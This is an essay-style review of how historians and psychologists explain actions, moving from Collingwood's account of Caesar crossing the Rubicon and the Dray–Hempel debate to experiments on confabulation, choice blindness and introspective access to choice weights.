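The philosopher and archaeologist R. G. Collingwood used Caesar's crossing of the Rubicon in *The Idea of History* (1946) to explain what historians study. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robin George Collingwood* (2006) quotes his distinction between the outside and the inside of an event. The outside is what we can describe in terms of bodies and their movements, here that Caesar and some other men crossed a river on a certain date. The inside is what we can describe only in terms of thought,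 here Caesar's defiance of the republican law that forbade a general to bring his army over the border. Collingwood held that an action consists of both.

According to the encyclopedia, "inside" should not be taken literally, as if it meant something hidden in Caesar's head. Someone might notice that crowds in Rome cheer whenever white smoke rises from the Sistine Chapel, but not understand why until they learn that the smoke announces a new pope. In the same way, a Roman on the riverbank who knew the law could have seen that Caesar was defying it. Some philosophers think that we perceive other people's minds like this all the time. Max Scheler, for instance, held that we see a person's joy in their laughter and do not infer it from their facial movements. But even the Roman who knew the law could not have seen why Caesar was defying it.

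### Rethinking Caesar's problem

Collingwood thought that historians work out why Caesar crossed the Rubicon by re-enacting his thought. They begin with the situation as he saw it. The Senate had ordered him to give up his army or become a public enemy, and two tribunes who had tried to veto the order fled north to join him. His opponents were threatening to prosecute him once he left office, and he wanted a second term as consul, which would protect him. Historians then think through his options, which were to obey and trust his enemies, go on negotiating while his rival Pompey raised troops, or march at once. They come to see the march as a solution because it let Caesar seize northern Italy before Pompey was ready.

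The agent's situation includes his mistaken beliefs. In one of Collingwood's examples, a man finds it hard to cross some mountains because he believes that devils live there. A historian who objects that there are no devils has not yet understood what the man is facing.

Collingwood also held that someone who follows an argument of Plato's correctly has the same thought as Plato, not a similar one. The encyclopedia takes this to be a claim about content. Two people who work through a proof on different days perform two acts of thinking, but there is only one proof. Robson (2024), in *Acts of Thought and Re-enactment in Collingwood's Philosophy of History*, examines a stranger claim of Collingwood's, that the historian revives the past act of thinking itself. Carol's act of thinking in the library on Wednesday and Harold's in his study on Thursday could then be the same act. Most commentators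 have ignored or rejected this claim. A historian of Caesar does not need it, because she needs to share only the content of his reasoning.

Early critics accused Collingwood of crediting historians with telepathy. According to the encyclopedia, however, he was describing what historians understand, not offering a method for finding it out. This answers the accusation but does not explain how a historian could know that the reasoning she has rethought was Caesar's.

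### Dray's calculations and Hempel's objection

In *Laws and Explanation in History* (1957), William Dray developed Collingwood's idea against philosophers who held that every explanation brings an event under a general law. One of them, Karl Popper, thought that explaining Caesar's crossing of the Rubicon by his ambition and energy relied on psychological laws too trivial to mention. Dray replied that historians usually want to know which considerations convinced an agent to act. In 1688, for example, Louis XIV stopped threatening the Dutch, which left William of Orange free to invade England. According to the historian G. M. Trevelyan, Louis expected the invasion to start a long civil war that would keep William and the English busy while France conquered Europe. Louis was wrong, but anyone who knows what he expected can see the point of what he did.

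Dray called the agent's reasoning a "calculation", though he did not think the agent had to go through it in words or even consciously. It is the calculation the agent would have gone through if he had had time, or if someone had later asked him to account for what he did. The historian starts with the considerations that are obvious to her. If the action still makes no sense, she looks for evidence of unusual beliefs, aims or principles and adds them until the calculation supports what the agent did. She must be able to follow the calculation herself, so repeating an agent's stated reason does not explain his action in Dray's sense if the reason still baffles her after she has allowed for his peculiar beliefs. A successful explanation shows that, from the agent's point of view, the action was "the thing to have done".

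Carl Hempel, the best-known defender of explanation by laws, objected that this shows only that the action would have been reasonable. *Dray on Rational Explanation* (1966) sets out the two men's patterns of explanation. Applied to Caesar, Dray's is:

1. Caesar was in a situation of a certain kind.
2. In a situation of that kind, the thing to do is to march.
3. Therefore Caesar marched.

The first two statements could both have been true even if Caesar had not crossed the Rubicon. Hempel's *Aspects of Scientific Explanation and Other Essays in the Philosophy of Science* (1965) therefore adds that the agent was rational at the time, and replaces the second statement with a generalisation about what rational agents do in such situations. He restated the objection in *Dispositional Explanation and the Covering-Law Model* (1974), arguing that a norm cannot explain why someone in fact acted, but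 a disposition to follow the norm can.

Dray argued that principles of action differ from laws. If some people in Caesar's position don't march, the law that everyone in that position marches is false. The principle that marching is the thing to do may still hold, and it still explains the conduct of those who act in accordance with it. But a person can act in accordance with a principle by coincidence. If Dray means that these people acted on the principle, he is saying that it influenced them, and Hempel thought the explanation had left out that influence.

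Hempel's own pattern has a similar gap. Suppose Caesar feared prosecution and also wanted supreme power, and that either would have made it rational to march. Hempel's premises are then true whichever motive we cite. He discusses a copper rod that is heated and stretched at the same time, and says that either the heat or the stress is enough to explain why it got longer. That seems right for the rod, because both were acting on it. Davidson's challenge, however, was about a desire that a person has but does not act on. Caesar's rationality doesn't show whether his wish for power contributed to his decision to march or made no difference.

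### What could show that Caesar acted on a reason

Dray did not think historians could settle such questions by imagination. To understand Disraeli, he wrote, a historian reads his letters, dispatches and speeches rather than simply asking what she would have done in his place. He accepted that a reconstructed calculation can work perfectly and still be the wrong one.

Hempel explains why conduct alone can be hard to interpret. If Henry puts on galoshes, this suggests he believes the streets are slushy, but only if he wants to keep his feet dry. We can use someone's behaviour to discover their beliefs only if we already know something about their aims, and vice versa.

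Even a frank confession does not fully explain an action, as Hempel shows with the Ems telegram of 1870. King William of Prussia had declined a demand from a French envoy and telegraphed an account of the meeting to Bismarck, his chief minister. Bismarck cut the text for publication so that the king seemed to have insulted the envoy, and France went to war. In his memoirs, Bismarck explained that he wanted a war to unite the German states, that Prussia had to appear to be under attack, and that he expected the shortened text to enrage the French. Hempel notes that this does not explain why the idea of editing the telegram occurred to him. Bismarck probably also considered alternatives that he does not mention. A historian who infers that he thought them less promising because he did not choose them is assuming the rationality she set out to demonstrate. Bismarck also wrote some twenty years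 later, when he had good reason to make his part in German unification look deliberate.

Letters written at the time are usually better evidence than memoirs, especially if the writer had no motive to deceive the recipient. Conduct is better evidence still when only one of the proposed reasons would explain it. Caesar wrote that he had marched to defend his honour against his enemies and to restore the rights of the tribunes. Asinius Pollio, who was with him at the river, later reported that Caesar said his enemies would have condemned him in court if he had not turned to his army for help. Cicero thought Caesar wanted power.

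Caesar's offers to his opponents help test these explanations. Before the crossing, he proposed to keep only two legions, or even one, until he was elected consul. A few weeks later, according to one of Cicero's letters, he offered to give up his provinces and come to Rome to stand for election in person. If he meant this, he was not set on war. The offer is also hard to reconcile with a fear of prosecution, because he would have come to Rome without the protection of a command. But he attached conditions, including that Pompey leave for Spain, and he may have expected a refusal. Pompey's side insisted that Caesar withdraw first, and he would not. If Pompey had gone, Caesar's next move would have been strong evidence of whether he meant the offer. Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC, but his victories may have given him an ambition he did not have at the Rubicon.

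### Empathy, simulation and charity

To use such evidence, historians have to judge what a person with a given aim would do. One old account says that we make such judgements by analogy. If I am angry when I behave in a certain way, and she is behaving in that way, I infer that she is angry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy* says that the German philosopher Theodor Lipps rejected this account in favour of *Einfühlung*, or "feeling into", which Edward Titchener translated as "empathy" in 1909. Lipps thought that people who see an angry face have an unnoticed tendency to imitate it, and that this is how they see the anger in it.

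Jane Heal and Karsten Stueber have defended something closer to re-enactment, which philosophers often call simulation. On this view, we imagine having another person's beliefs and aims, then think through their situation ourselves. To predict a competent friend's answer to a sum, we do the sum, and we don't need a theory of how the friend's mind works. Heal argued that no theory could replace such thinking, because almost any belief might bear on a decision, and we find out which ones do by thinking about the decision.

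Hempel had dismissed empathy as merely a way of coming up with hypotheses. He argued that a historian who cannot imagine being a paranoid ruler may still be able to explain the ruler's actions from what psychologists know about paranoia. Dray replied that Hempel had confused two claims: that we can *find out* why someone acted only by putting ourselves in their position, and that we can *understand* why they acted only by doing so. Dray defended the second. Hempel's historian might predict what the paranoid ruler will do next without seeing any point in it. But the reply also limits what simulation can prove. If I imagine Caesar's position and conclude that I should march, I have found a line of thought that leads to marching, but it would feel just as convincing to me if Caesar had marched for some other reason.

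*Empathy for a reason* objects that Stueber's account does not fit actions that come from emotion, because understanding them requires some grasp of what the emotion is like. Anger may have made Caesar march sooner than any calculation justified, just as it made Arthur shout at the traffic warden. A historian who rethought only Caesar's calculations would miss this. But his anger would be only an explanatory reason for the timing.

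Davidson imagined an interpreter trying to understand speakers of an unknown language. She cannot tell what they mean without knowing what they believe, or what they believe without knowing what they mean. Davidson's solution was a principle of charity, which requires her to start by assuming that the speakers are mostly consistent and mostly right about their surroundings. If they utter the same sentence whenever it starts to rain, she can then guess that it means it is raining. Dennett's intentional stance relies on a similar assumption of rationality.

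An interpreter whose charity means always looking for the most sensible reason for an action will sometimes credit the agent with a better reason than he had. Dray thought historians rightly presume that people have sufficient reasons for what they do, but that evidence can defeat the presumption. He quotes a historian of the chaotic months before Charles II returned to England in 1660, who found "no logic or reason" in them and thought General Monck's changes of side called for a psychologist. Hempel adds that people may overlook something they know, forget one of their aims or make a mistake in reasoning, especially when they are tired or in a hurry.

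### Schutz and the meaning of an action for the agent

Alfred Schutz, an Austrian philosopher and sociologist, doubted that an observer could ever fully grasp what an action means to the agent. In *The Phenomenology of the Social World* (1932) he distinguished this subjective meaning from the objective meaning an observer gives to the same conduct. The subjective meaning comes from the agent's plan, and only the agent knows how far the plan extends. Someone watching a man chop wood may think he has finished when he puts down the axe, though the man may be only halfway through building a fence. A Roman on the riverbank might have seen the crossing as the start of a march on Rome, though Caesar may have meant it as a way of getting better terms.

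Schutz also distinguished "in-order-to" motives from "because" motives. A robber's in-order-to motive is the money he hopes to get, while his because motive lies in his past, perhaps in his upbringing or the company he kept. While people are acting, they attend to what they are trying to bring about. They can discover their because motives only by looking back at themselves as an observer would, so a well-informed observer may do better. A biographer might see more clearly than Caesar did that years of command in Gaul had left him unable to take orders from the Senate, but this too would be only an explanatory reason.

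Friedrich Schleiermacher, a founder of the modern theory of interpretation, said that an interpreter should try to understand an author first as well as the author did, and then better. He argued that an interpreter has to become aware of much that the author did without thinking, such as following the rules of a language. A grammarian may well know better than Caesar why he used a subjunctive in a particular sentence, but that doesn't mean the grammarian knows better what Caesar wanted the sentence to achieve.

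Hans-Georg Gadamer rejected the idea that interpreters can understand an author better than the author understood himself. He said that each generation understands the past differently because interpreters bring their own outlook to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with Collingwood's belief that a historian can recover a past thought as it was. Gadamer's view is plausible for the significance of the crossing, which looks different to people who know that the republic fell. It is less plausible for Caesar's reasons, because whether he marched out of fear of a trial does not depend on who is asking.

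### Reasons that Caesar did not know

Re-enactment can represent a reason that the agent did not know he had, as long as he could have seen it as counting in favour of the action. If a calculation is what the agent would have said when asked to account for his action, re-enactment seems limited to reasons he could have given. But suppose that Caesar sincerely believed he was marching for the tribunes, when in fact he was marching for power. A historian can rethink the reasoning for seizing power as easily as the reasoning for defending the tribunes. Similarly, anyone can follow the reasoning that leads from wanting Charles's house to poisoning him, whether or not the nephew admits to it. Re-enactment cannot make sense of the Booth who unconsciously took Lincoln for his own father, because no calculation makes that a reason to shoot the president.

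But re-enactment cannot show that Caesar acted on the hidden reason. Both lines of thought lead to the march, so the historian has to choose between them on other evidence. Dray noticed that the presumption of rationality can lead people to attribute unconscious motives, and that psychoanalysts take this further than historians normally would. Whenever an agent's own account fits his conduct badly, an interpreter can invent a hidden aim that fits it better. A hidden aim is more credible if it also explains something the interpreter did not introduce it to explain. If Caesar had turned down terms that gave him safety, the consulship and the tribunes' rights but no lasting power, the case for a hidden ambition would be much stronger, but his enemies never offered him such terms.

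Experimenters can offer people whatever terms they like. Hempel describes a 1957 study by Davidson, Patrick Suppes and Sidney Siegel in which people repeatedly chose between two bets. Each bet would win or lose them a small sum, depending on something like the roll of a specially marked die. From these choices, the researchers could work out how likely a person thought each outcome was and how much they valued each sum. The choices fitted quite well with the hypothesis that people pick the bet with the higher expected utility, which is the total value of its outcomes to them, each weighted by how likely they think it is. Hempel points out that people are normally quite unaware of these quantities, so they cannot have used them in deliberating. The researchers had therefore reconstructed a calculation that their subjects could not have reported. It is doubtful that they had found a hidden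 reason, since a person who picked a bet because it looked better was right about why they picked it, and the calculation only measured how much better it looked.

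## Shoppers choosing stockings and people who misreport their reasons

The people who chose between bets for Davidson and his colleagues knew they were picking the bet that looked better to them. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people are often wrong about why they chose something, even when a psychologist asks them seconds later.

Nisbett and Wilson's best-known evidence came from a display of nylon stockings. Under the guise of a consumer survey, interviewers asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs was of the best quality, and then why they had chosen that pair. Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani, citing a later paper by Wilson and Nisbett, report in *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* that 12 per cent chose the leftmost pair, 17 per cent the next, 31 per cent the third and 40 per cent the rightmost. Nobody mentioned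 position, and when interviewers asked directly whether it might have affected the choice, almost everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance that suggested they thought they had misheard or were dealing with a madman. Nisbett and Wilson had found the effect by accident, after failing to influence shoppers with the smell of the garments. They suggested that people who are used to shopping around hold off choosing the first things they see.

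By these percentages, 21 of the 52 people chose the rightmost pair and 6 the leftmost, when chance would give each pair about 13. Position could have produced this result by changing only about 11 choices. The experiment therefore shows that position influenced the group, but not which people were influenced. Some of those who denied the influence may have been right, and an outsider who told a particular shopper that she chose her pair because it was on the right could easily be wrong.

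Nisbett and Wilson found similar mistakes elsewhere. They had 81 students memorise pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later gave them tasks such as naming a detergent. The word pairs doubled the frequency of answers such as "Tide", from 10 to 20 per cent on average. Students could remember the pairs but hardly ever mentioned them as a reason. They said their mothers used Tide, or that they liked the box. People also reported influences that made no difference. In another study, students read a scene from a John Updike novel in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out had no detectable effect on how moving students found the scene, but 86 per cent of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact.

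Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They also accepted that people may often have been right to say that something else influenced them more. The researchers' own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the subjects' reports, and they knew more than the shoppers only because they had counted the choices.

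### Explaining oneself as an observer would

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that when people can't observe what influences them, they explain themselves using common theories about what causes what. Someone who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may have asked himself why people enjoy parties, then checked that no one he strongly disliked was there. Most people consider knit and sheerness plausible reasons for liking stockings, but not their position on a table.

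If this is right, an observer who shares the same theories should explain a person's judgement about as well as the person can. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this. Women read a long file about an applicant for a job as a counsellor in a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five factors: whether the applicant was attractive, whether she had a good academic record, whether she had been in a serious car accident, whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she was, and said how each factor had affected each judgement. Observers who had not read the file said how such factors would affect their own judgements.

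The readers' average answers closely matched the observers', with correlations between 0.77 and 0.99, where 1 would be a perfect match. For judgements of intelligence, both groups' answers also closely matched the real effects of the factors, with correlations of 0.94 for the readers and 0.98 for the observers. On the other three judgements, the readers' answers bore almost no relation to the real effects (correlations of −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11), and the observers did no better. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate report is evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's.

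That is a reasonable standard for an agent's authority, but the experiment is a rough test of it. Each correlation rests on only five factors. The averages also hide individual differences. If one reader knew that spilled coffee endeared people to her and another that it irritated her, both could be right without affecting the average. Adair and Spinner (1981) objected in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* that similarity between subjects and observers is a confounded test of whether subjects have access to their own minds. Two people can give the same answer for different reasons. Anscombe's shopper and the detective who follows him both know that he is buying butter, but only the detective learns it by watching. An observer may also predict a reader's answer by imagining her own reaction, without using any theory.

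Nisbett and Wilson also claimed less than people often think. They accepted that people know their own emotions, plans and sensations better than observers do, and know whether they were pursuing a particular intention. They doubted that people can observe how one thing leads to another in their minds. Ruth might therefore know that she meant to protect her sister, but be no better able than her friend to say how much curiosity had influenced her.

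### Reasons for choosing a face they had rejected

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a card trick to show that particular people were wrong about their reasons, which the stocking experiment could not do. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the trials, the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs, handed the participant the one they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it.

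Participants noticed the switch at once in only 13 per cent of these trials. The figure rises to at most 26 per cent when it includes those who said afterwards that they had noticed. Some participants had two seconds to choose, some had five, and others had as long as they liked. Those with unlimited time noticed more often, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference. Johansson and Hall call the failure to notice "choice blindness".

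Some of the reasons people gave could not have been their reasons for the original choice. A participant who had chosen a blonde woman, but was handed a photograph of a dark-haired one, might say he had chosen her for her dark hair. Others described the face they had actually chosen, for instance by praising the woman's smile when the woman in the photograph they now held looked solemn. Many answers would have fitted either face, because they mentioned only a nose or a personality. Raters who did not know which photographs had been switched found the explanations of switched choices just as confident, detailed and emotional as the rest. *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) reports a follow-up with 80 participants. Word counts and a computer analysis of meaning again showed very few differences between 163 explanations of switched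 choices and 228 ordinary ones.

If the participant with the dark-haired photograph was sincere, he was confabulating, meaning that he gave a false explanation without realizing he had made it up. The experimenter can know this without asking him anything more, but still doesn't learn why he preferred the blonde woman. His mistake also doesn't show that people invent their ordinary explanations. Someone who wrongly believes he chose this photograph will naturally look at it for what attracted him, and the same method might give the right answer when nobody has switched the photographs. The similarity between true and false explanations shows only that a listener can't tell them apart by how they sound.

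### What later experiments found

Later studies of position have had mixed results. Nakajima and colleagues list experiments that found a preference for items on the right and others that found one for the middle. In one, shoppers choosing athletic socks favoured the right only when they were short of time. A direct replication of the stocking study also had mixed results. In field studies that Nakajima and colleagues ran in Japan, diners took about twice as many chopsticks from the right-hand bin as from the left, but supermarket shoppers choosing between two rows of the same product took only 54 per cent from the right. Position can clearly affect choices, but the strong effect on the stocking shoppers doesn't hold generally.

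Choice blindness has a better record. In *Magic at the marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) extended the method to supermarket shoppers. The shoppers chose between two jams or two teas, then sampled their choice again after the experimenters had secretly switched the contents. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, report that the effect has appeared in various domains. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, 60 people detected 34 per cent of switches between neutral faces and 18 per cent of switches between sad ones.

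People who don't report a switch may still have noticed it. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, only about 10 per cent of adolescents reported the switch at the time, but more than half said later that they had noticed it. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) measured the pupils of people looking at switched pictures, because pupils widen with surprise. The pupils widened whether or not the person reported the switch. After the experimenters explained the trick, participants could also identify switches they had not mentioned. Grassi and colleagues conclude that people often notice but hesitate to speak up, perhaps because they think they pressed the wrong key or don't want to challenge the experimenter.

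If so, some of the apparent confabulation was politeness. A person who knows she is holding the wrong photograph and praises it anyway has no false belief about her reasons. But a person's pupils might react to an unexpected picture before she realises anything is wrong, and someone who learns about the trick later may work out which pictures were switched by remembering which ones she liked. Grassi and colleagues also used a computer and gave people five seconds to look before they had to explain their choices. Their results cast doubt on whether the original detection rates measure how often people are deceived, though they don't show that nobody was.

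### No motives, or unreliable reports

Some psychologists and philosophers have drawn sceptical conclusions from such experiments. Hubacher Haerle's *On Self-Knowledge of Motives* distinguishes a strong version of this scepticism from a weak one. The psychologist Nick Chater defends the strong version. He thinks that processes which vary greatly with context determine what people do, and that nobody can uncover their true motives because there are none to find. On this view, interpreting a real person is no different from interpreting a character in a novel. Asking why a shopper chose her stockings would be like asking why Huck lied to the slave hunters if Twain had never decided why.

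The experiments don't support such a strong conclusion. If one pair of stockings had a large hole in it, hardly any shoppers would choose it, and those who avoided it could say why. If the experimenter moved the hole to another pair, shoppers would avoid that one instead. This is the same kind of evidence that shows that position affects choices, and here it supports the shoppers' own explanations. Nisbett and Wilson gave a similar example of a man who correctly says he dislikes a stranger because the stranger walked up and hit him.

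Weak sceptics accept that people have motives but think that reports of them are too unreliable to count as knowledge. Many of them think that talk about motives has some purpose other than accuracy. Wilson, in his later work, suggests that people use it to construct a story about themselves. John Doris suggests that they use it to express their values, and Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber suggest that they use it to justify themselves and manage their reputations. If so, a person might occasionally name her real motive, but only by luck.

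Wanting a good reputation gives people an incentive to misdescribe their motives, but it doesn't explain the shoppers' answers very well, since few people would think worse of someone for choosing the stockings on the right. The incentive also doesn't show that explanations which help a person's reputation are usually false. Someone whose friends know her well may protect her reputation best by telling them the truth.

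### Her reason for choosing and the reason she chose

Both kinds of sceptic assume that the shoppers gave the wrong reasons. Sandis (2015), in *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons*, argues that Nisbett and Wilson confused the reason why a person chose something with that person's reason for choosing it. Mad cow disease may be the reason why a cow died, but it was not the cow's reason for dying. Similarly, the position of a pair of stockings may explain why a shopper chose it without being a consideration she acted on. In the terms used for Othello and the traffic warden, position was an explanatory reason. Her motivating reason may have been that the pair was smoother, which she falsely believed.

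Sandis applies this to an older marketing study in which housewives spent a few weeks trying the same detergent in three boxes of different colours. They complained that the detergent in the yellow box was too strong and that the one in the blue box left clothes dirty, but they praised the third. The colours explain why they thought this. But a woman who then bought the third detergent would be buying it because she believed it washed better, and she would be right that this was her reason even though the detergents were identical.

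On this account, the experimenter knows a cause of the shopper's choice that she does not, but that cause is not her reason. This fits the detergent study well, because the women formed their opinions over several weeks before reporting them. It is harder to apply to the stockings, because nobody recorded what shoppers thought before they chose. A shopper might have picked a pair and noticed how smooth it was only when the interviewer asked. The choice-blindness experiments suggest that people can find good points in something they have just rejected, so they could surely find them in something they picked without much thought.

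Nakajima and colleagues suspect that people often favour the right because most of them are right-handed. In an earlier experiment, Nakajima and others put a blood-pressure cuff on one of each participant's arms, which led people to use a particular hand without realising that this was the cuff's purpose. Those who used their right hand took 62 per cent of items from the rightmost row, and those who used their left took 63 per cent from the leftmost. If the stocking shoppers chose a pair because of the hand they used, smoothness was not their reason, but it may have been if a pair's position made it look or feel better. Researchers could investigate whether position has this effect by asking people to describe all four pairs before choosing one.

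*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes an argument related to Sandis's argument about the stocking study. Introspection should tell people about the process of deciding, but sceptics have tested whether it tells them about the psychological causes of that process. A shopper can know that she compared two pairs and chose the smoother one without knowing what made it seem smoother.

Nisbett and Wilson also claimed that people reach even their correct explanations by inference. Cox (2018) argues in *Knowing Why* that their findings don't establish this, because they can also be explained in a way that allows people to know why they act without inferring it. Mistakes alone don't show that people are inferring. People sometimes misread a sign they can see clearly, but this doesn't mean that they always work out what signs say from general theories about signs. However, people's feeling that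 they know their reasons directly doesn't settle the matter in Cox's favour, since participants in the choice-blindness experiments gave their false explanations as confidently as their true ones.

### More than one motive

Hubacher Haerle accepts that a motive must be a cause, so he can't answer the sceptic by saying that shoppers gave good justifications for their choices. A person knows her motive only if it helped cause the action and her belief about it isn't right merely by luck. He argues that sceptics wrongly assume each action has one true motive. If the stockings' position influenced the shopper, they infer that the quality she mentioned did not. But position and her liking for the stockings might have jointly led her to choose them, or position might have made the stockings look nicer and so led her to choose them.

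Wilson describes a woman who orders a chicken sandwich instead of her usual burger because it is healthier. Earlier that day she saw someone very overweight, which made her think about her own weight without her realising it. Hubacher Haerle replies that her explanation is incomplete but true. No explanation of an action mentions all its causes, and she does not need to know why health was on her mind to know that she ordered the sandwich for her health.

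This reply works better for the sandwich than for the stockings. The sandwich was healthier than the burger, which can explain why she chose it. All four pairs of stockings had the same knit, so the knit might explain why a shopper liked the pair she chose, but it can't explain why she preferred that pair to the others unless its knit looked different to her. Hubacher Haerle's argument shows that the shopper may have known her motive, and he claims only that the evidence fits this reading as well as the sceptical one.

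He also considers a stricter requirement, that a person must know a *relevant* cause of her action, not just a minor one. Scepticism would then be more plausible, since the stockings' position predicted the shoppers' choices better than anything the shoppers mentioned. He is not convinced that knowledge of motives requires this. But if Ruth correctly believed that concern for her sister played a small part in her opening the letter, and didn't know that curiosity played a much larger one, her friend would still understand the action better than she did.

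Hubacher Haerle admits that his reply doesn't cover choice blindness, where people cite a feature found only in the photograph they rejected, which can't have contributed to their choice. He doubts that those results apply to everyday life, where people rarely have to explain a choice that someone has secretly switched. The shoppers and participants also had to answer quickly and alone, whereas people who want to understand their motives can keep a diary or talk to friends. That is a fair defence of self-knowledge in general, but a person who learns her motive from a friend relies on an outsider's understanding of it. In his doctoral thesis, *Action, Motive, and Self-Knowledge* (2024), he argues that people can act on reasons they don't know about. Setiya denied this when he discussed Freud's inkstand.

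### How well people recognise their biases

Nisbett and Wilson wrote that their subjects were "virtually never accurate" about what had influenced them. In *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?*, Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues (2025) tested this on a larger scale. Across two studies, 727 people did tasks that each induced one of 11 well-known biases, and then said whether and how they thought the bias had influenced them. The biases included the halo effect, in which liking someone overall improves one's opinion of their particular qualities, and anchoring, in which a number people have just seen pulls their estimates towards it.

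Across the tasks, people's reports of how much each bias had affected them had a correlation of 0.3 to 0.45 with its actual effect. Many participants were almost perfectly accurate, while others were much less so. This is strong evidence that people are sometimes aware of such influences. But correlations of this size leave most of the variation unexplained, and the researchers asked about each bias specifically. A person who would never think to mention an anchor may recognise its influence once somebody suggests it, although almost all the stocking shoppers denied the effect of position even when interviewers suggested it.

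Accurate answers also don't show that people learned about these influences by introspection. Someone may know from experience that the first price she hears tends to sway her, and conclude that it probably did this time. A friend who has often shopped with her could draw the same conclusion.

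## Choosers compared with observers in renting homes and picking films

To find out whether a shopper knows anything about her choices that a friend couldn't work out, researchers have to ask both the same questions and score their answers against the same standard. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) did this in five studies with 1,144 people, and other researchers have since adapted the method for language models.

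Each chooser made 100 choices between two options, with a table showing how each option rated on nine attributes. In two studies the options were imaginary homes to rent, which differed in attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In a third they were real films, rated on qualities such as plot, dialogue and cinematography, and choosers had to watch the trailer of one film they had picked. The researchers told choosers to pay attention to how they were choosing, but didn't warn them that they would have to describe it. Afterwards the choosers reported how much they had cared about each attribute.

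### What an attribute weight is

An attribute weight is a number that represents how much an attribute counts in someone's choices. Suppose Anna gives size a weight of 0.8 and kitchen quality a weight of 0.2, and ignores everything else. On a scale from 0 to 1, home A scores 0.75 for size and 0.25 for its kitchen, while home B scores 0.25 for size and 1 for its kitchen. Multiplying each score by its weight and adding the results gives the value of each home to Anna:

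- Home A: (0.8 × 0.75) + (0.2 × 0.25) = 0.65
- Home B: (0.8 × 0.25) + (0.2 × 1) = 0.40

Anna chooses home A. Ben, who has the same two weights but swapped, values home A at 0.35 and home B at 0.85, so he chooses home B.

Someone who sees Anna take home A learns only that size matters to her at least one and a half times as much as the kitchen. If she later turns down a home that scores 0.2 higher for size but 0.9 lower for its kitchen, size must matter at most four and a half times as much. Each further choice can narrow the range. Morris and colleagues used a statistical model to find which weights for the nine attributes best fitted a person's 100 choices. The model allows for some inconsistency, especially when two options are close in value. A weight can be negative, as traffic's would be for someone who wanted a quiet street.

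Many people take shortcuts. Some go by a single attribute, some give equal weight to every attribute they care about, and some notice which option is better on each attribute but not by how much. Morris and colleagues found that only 40 per cent of people used the full method Anna uses. Earlier researchers had assumed that everyone used it, so they probably misjudged how well people could describe their own choices.

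### How choosers and observers scored

For each chooser, the researchers calculated the correlation between the nine weights the person reported and the nine weights fitted to that person's choices. The average was 0.80 in one home-rental study, 0.86 in the other and 0.57 for films. When the researchers described the home-rental studies to 147 decision scientists who had not heard of them, their predictions averaged 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted higher.

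The scores for homes were high partly because about half of those choosers relied on a single attribute and needed only to name it. Without these people, the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82. Choosers were worse at describing how they had combined the attributes. Between 35 and 47 per cent correctly identified the shortcuts they had used, compared with about 17 per cent expected from guessing.

The researchers then paired each of 421 observers with a chooser from the first home-rental study or the film study. The observer saw the same 100 pairs of options, waited seven seconds, learned which option the chooser had picked and had to select it too. Observers earned a bonus for accuracy and choosers had not, but the observers' average correlation was still lower, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. Nisbett and Wilson had looked for such an advantage over observers and found none.

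Subtracting these differences from the choosers' averages gives the observers about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films. The observers were therefore still well informed about homes, and did better than the decision scientists had expected the choosers themselves to do. Films may have been harder because only 15 per cent of film choosers relied on a single attribute. An observer can see that someone who repeatedly picks the larger home wants space, but it is much harder to spot that someone is weighing a mixture of plot, dialogue and cinematography.

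### What the choosers had to go on

The choosers must have had some source of information that the observers lacked. Morris and colleagues think it was probably introspection, but they also consider that choosers might have remembered looking for homes in the past, or relied on a general opinion of themselves, such as that they hate small rooms. If so, people with more experience of choosing homes or films should have given more accurate reports, and they did not. Observers who resembled their chooser in age, race and so on were also no more accurate than other observers. This second finding is weaker evidence, because two women of the same age and background can have very different opinions of themselves.

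A chooser might also know her weights because she decided on them. After a few tables she might resolve to take the larger home every time. She would then know her rule much as the man on his way to buy a hammer knows what he is going for, without observing her own mind or studying her past choices. This would explain why people who used one attribute were accurate. It is less convincing for people like Anna, since hardly anyone decides to count the kitchen a quarter as much as the size.

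### Reports of generous motives

Many people who would readily admit that they care about kitchens would be reluctant to admit that they prefer money for themselves to money for charity. Carlson, Yu and Crockett (2020), in *Self-inferred desires to benefit self and other*, asked 71 people to choose repeatedly between the two and to report how strong each desire was. People were very confident in their reports, which tended to agree with estimates based on their choices.

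A poster, *Bridging self-report and choice modelling to investigate the accuracy of self-inferred preferences*, explains how such estimates work. The difference in value between keeping *s* dollars and giving *c* dollars to charity is *s* − α*c*, where α is how much a dollar for the charity is worth to the person compared with a dollar for herself. Someone with an α of 0.5 would keep $3 rather than give $4, because 3 − (0.5 × 4) is 1. She would give $5 rather than keep $2, because 2 − (0.5 × 5) is −0.5. The researchers estimated α from 52 such choices and asked participants how much they had wanted to earn money for the Red Cross compared with money for themselves.

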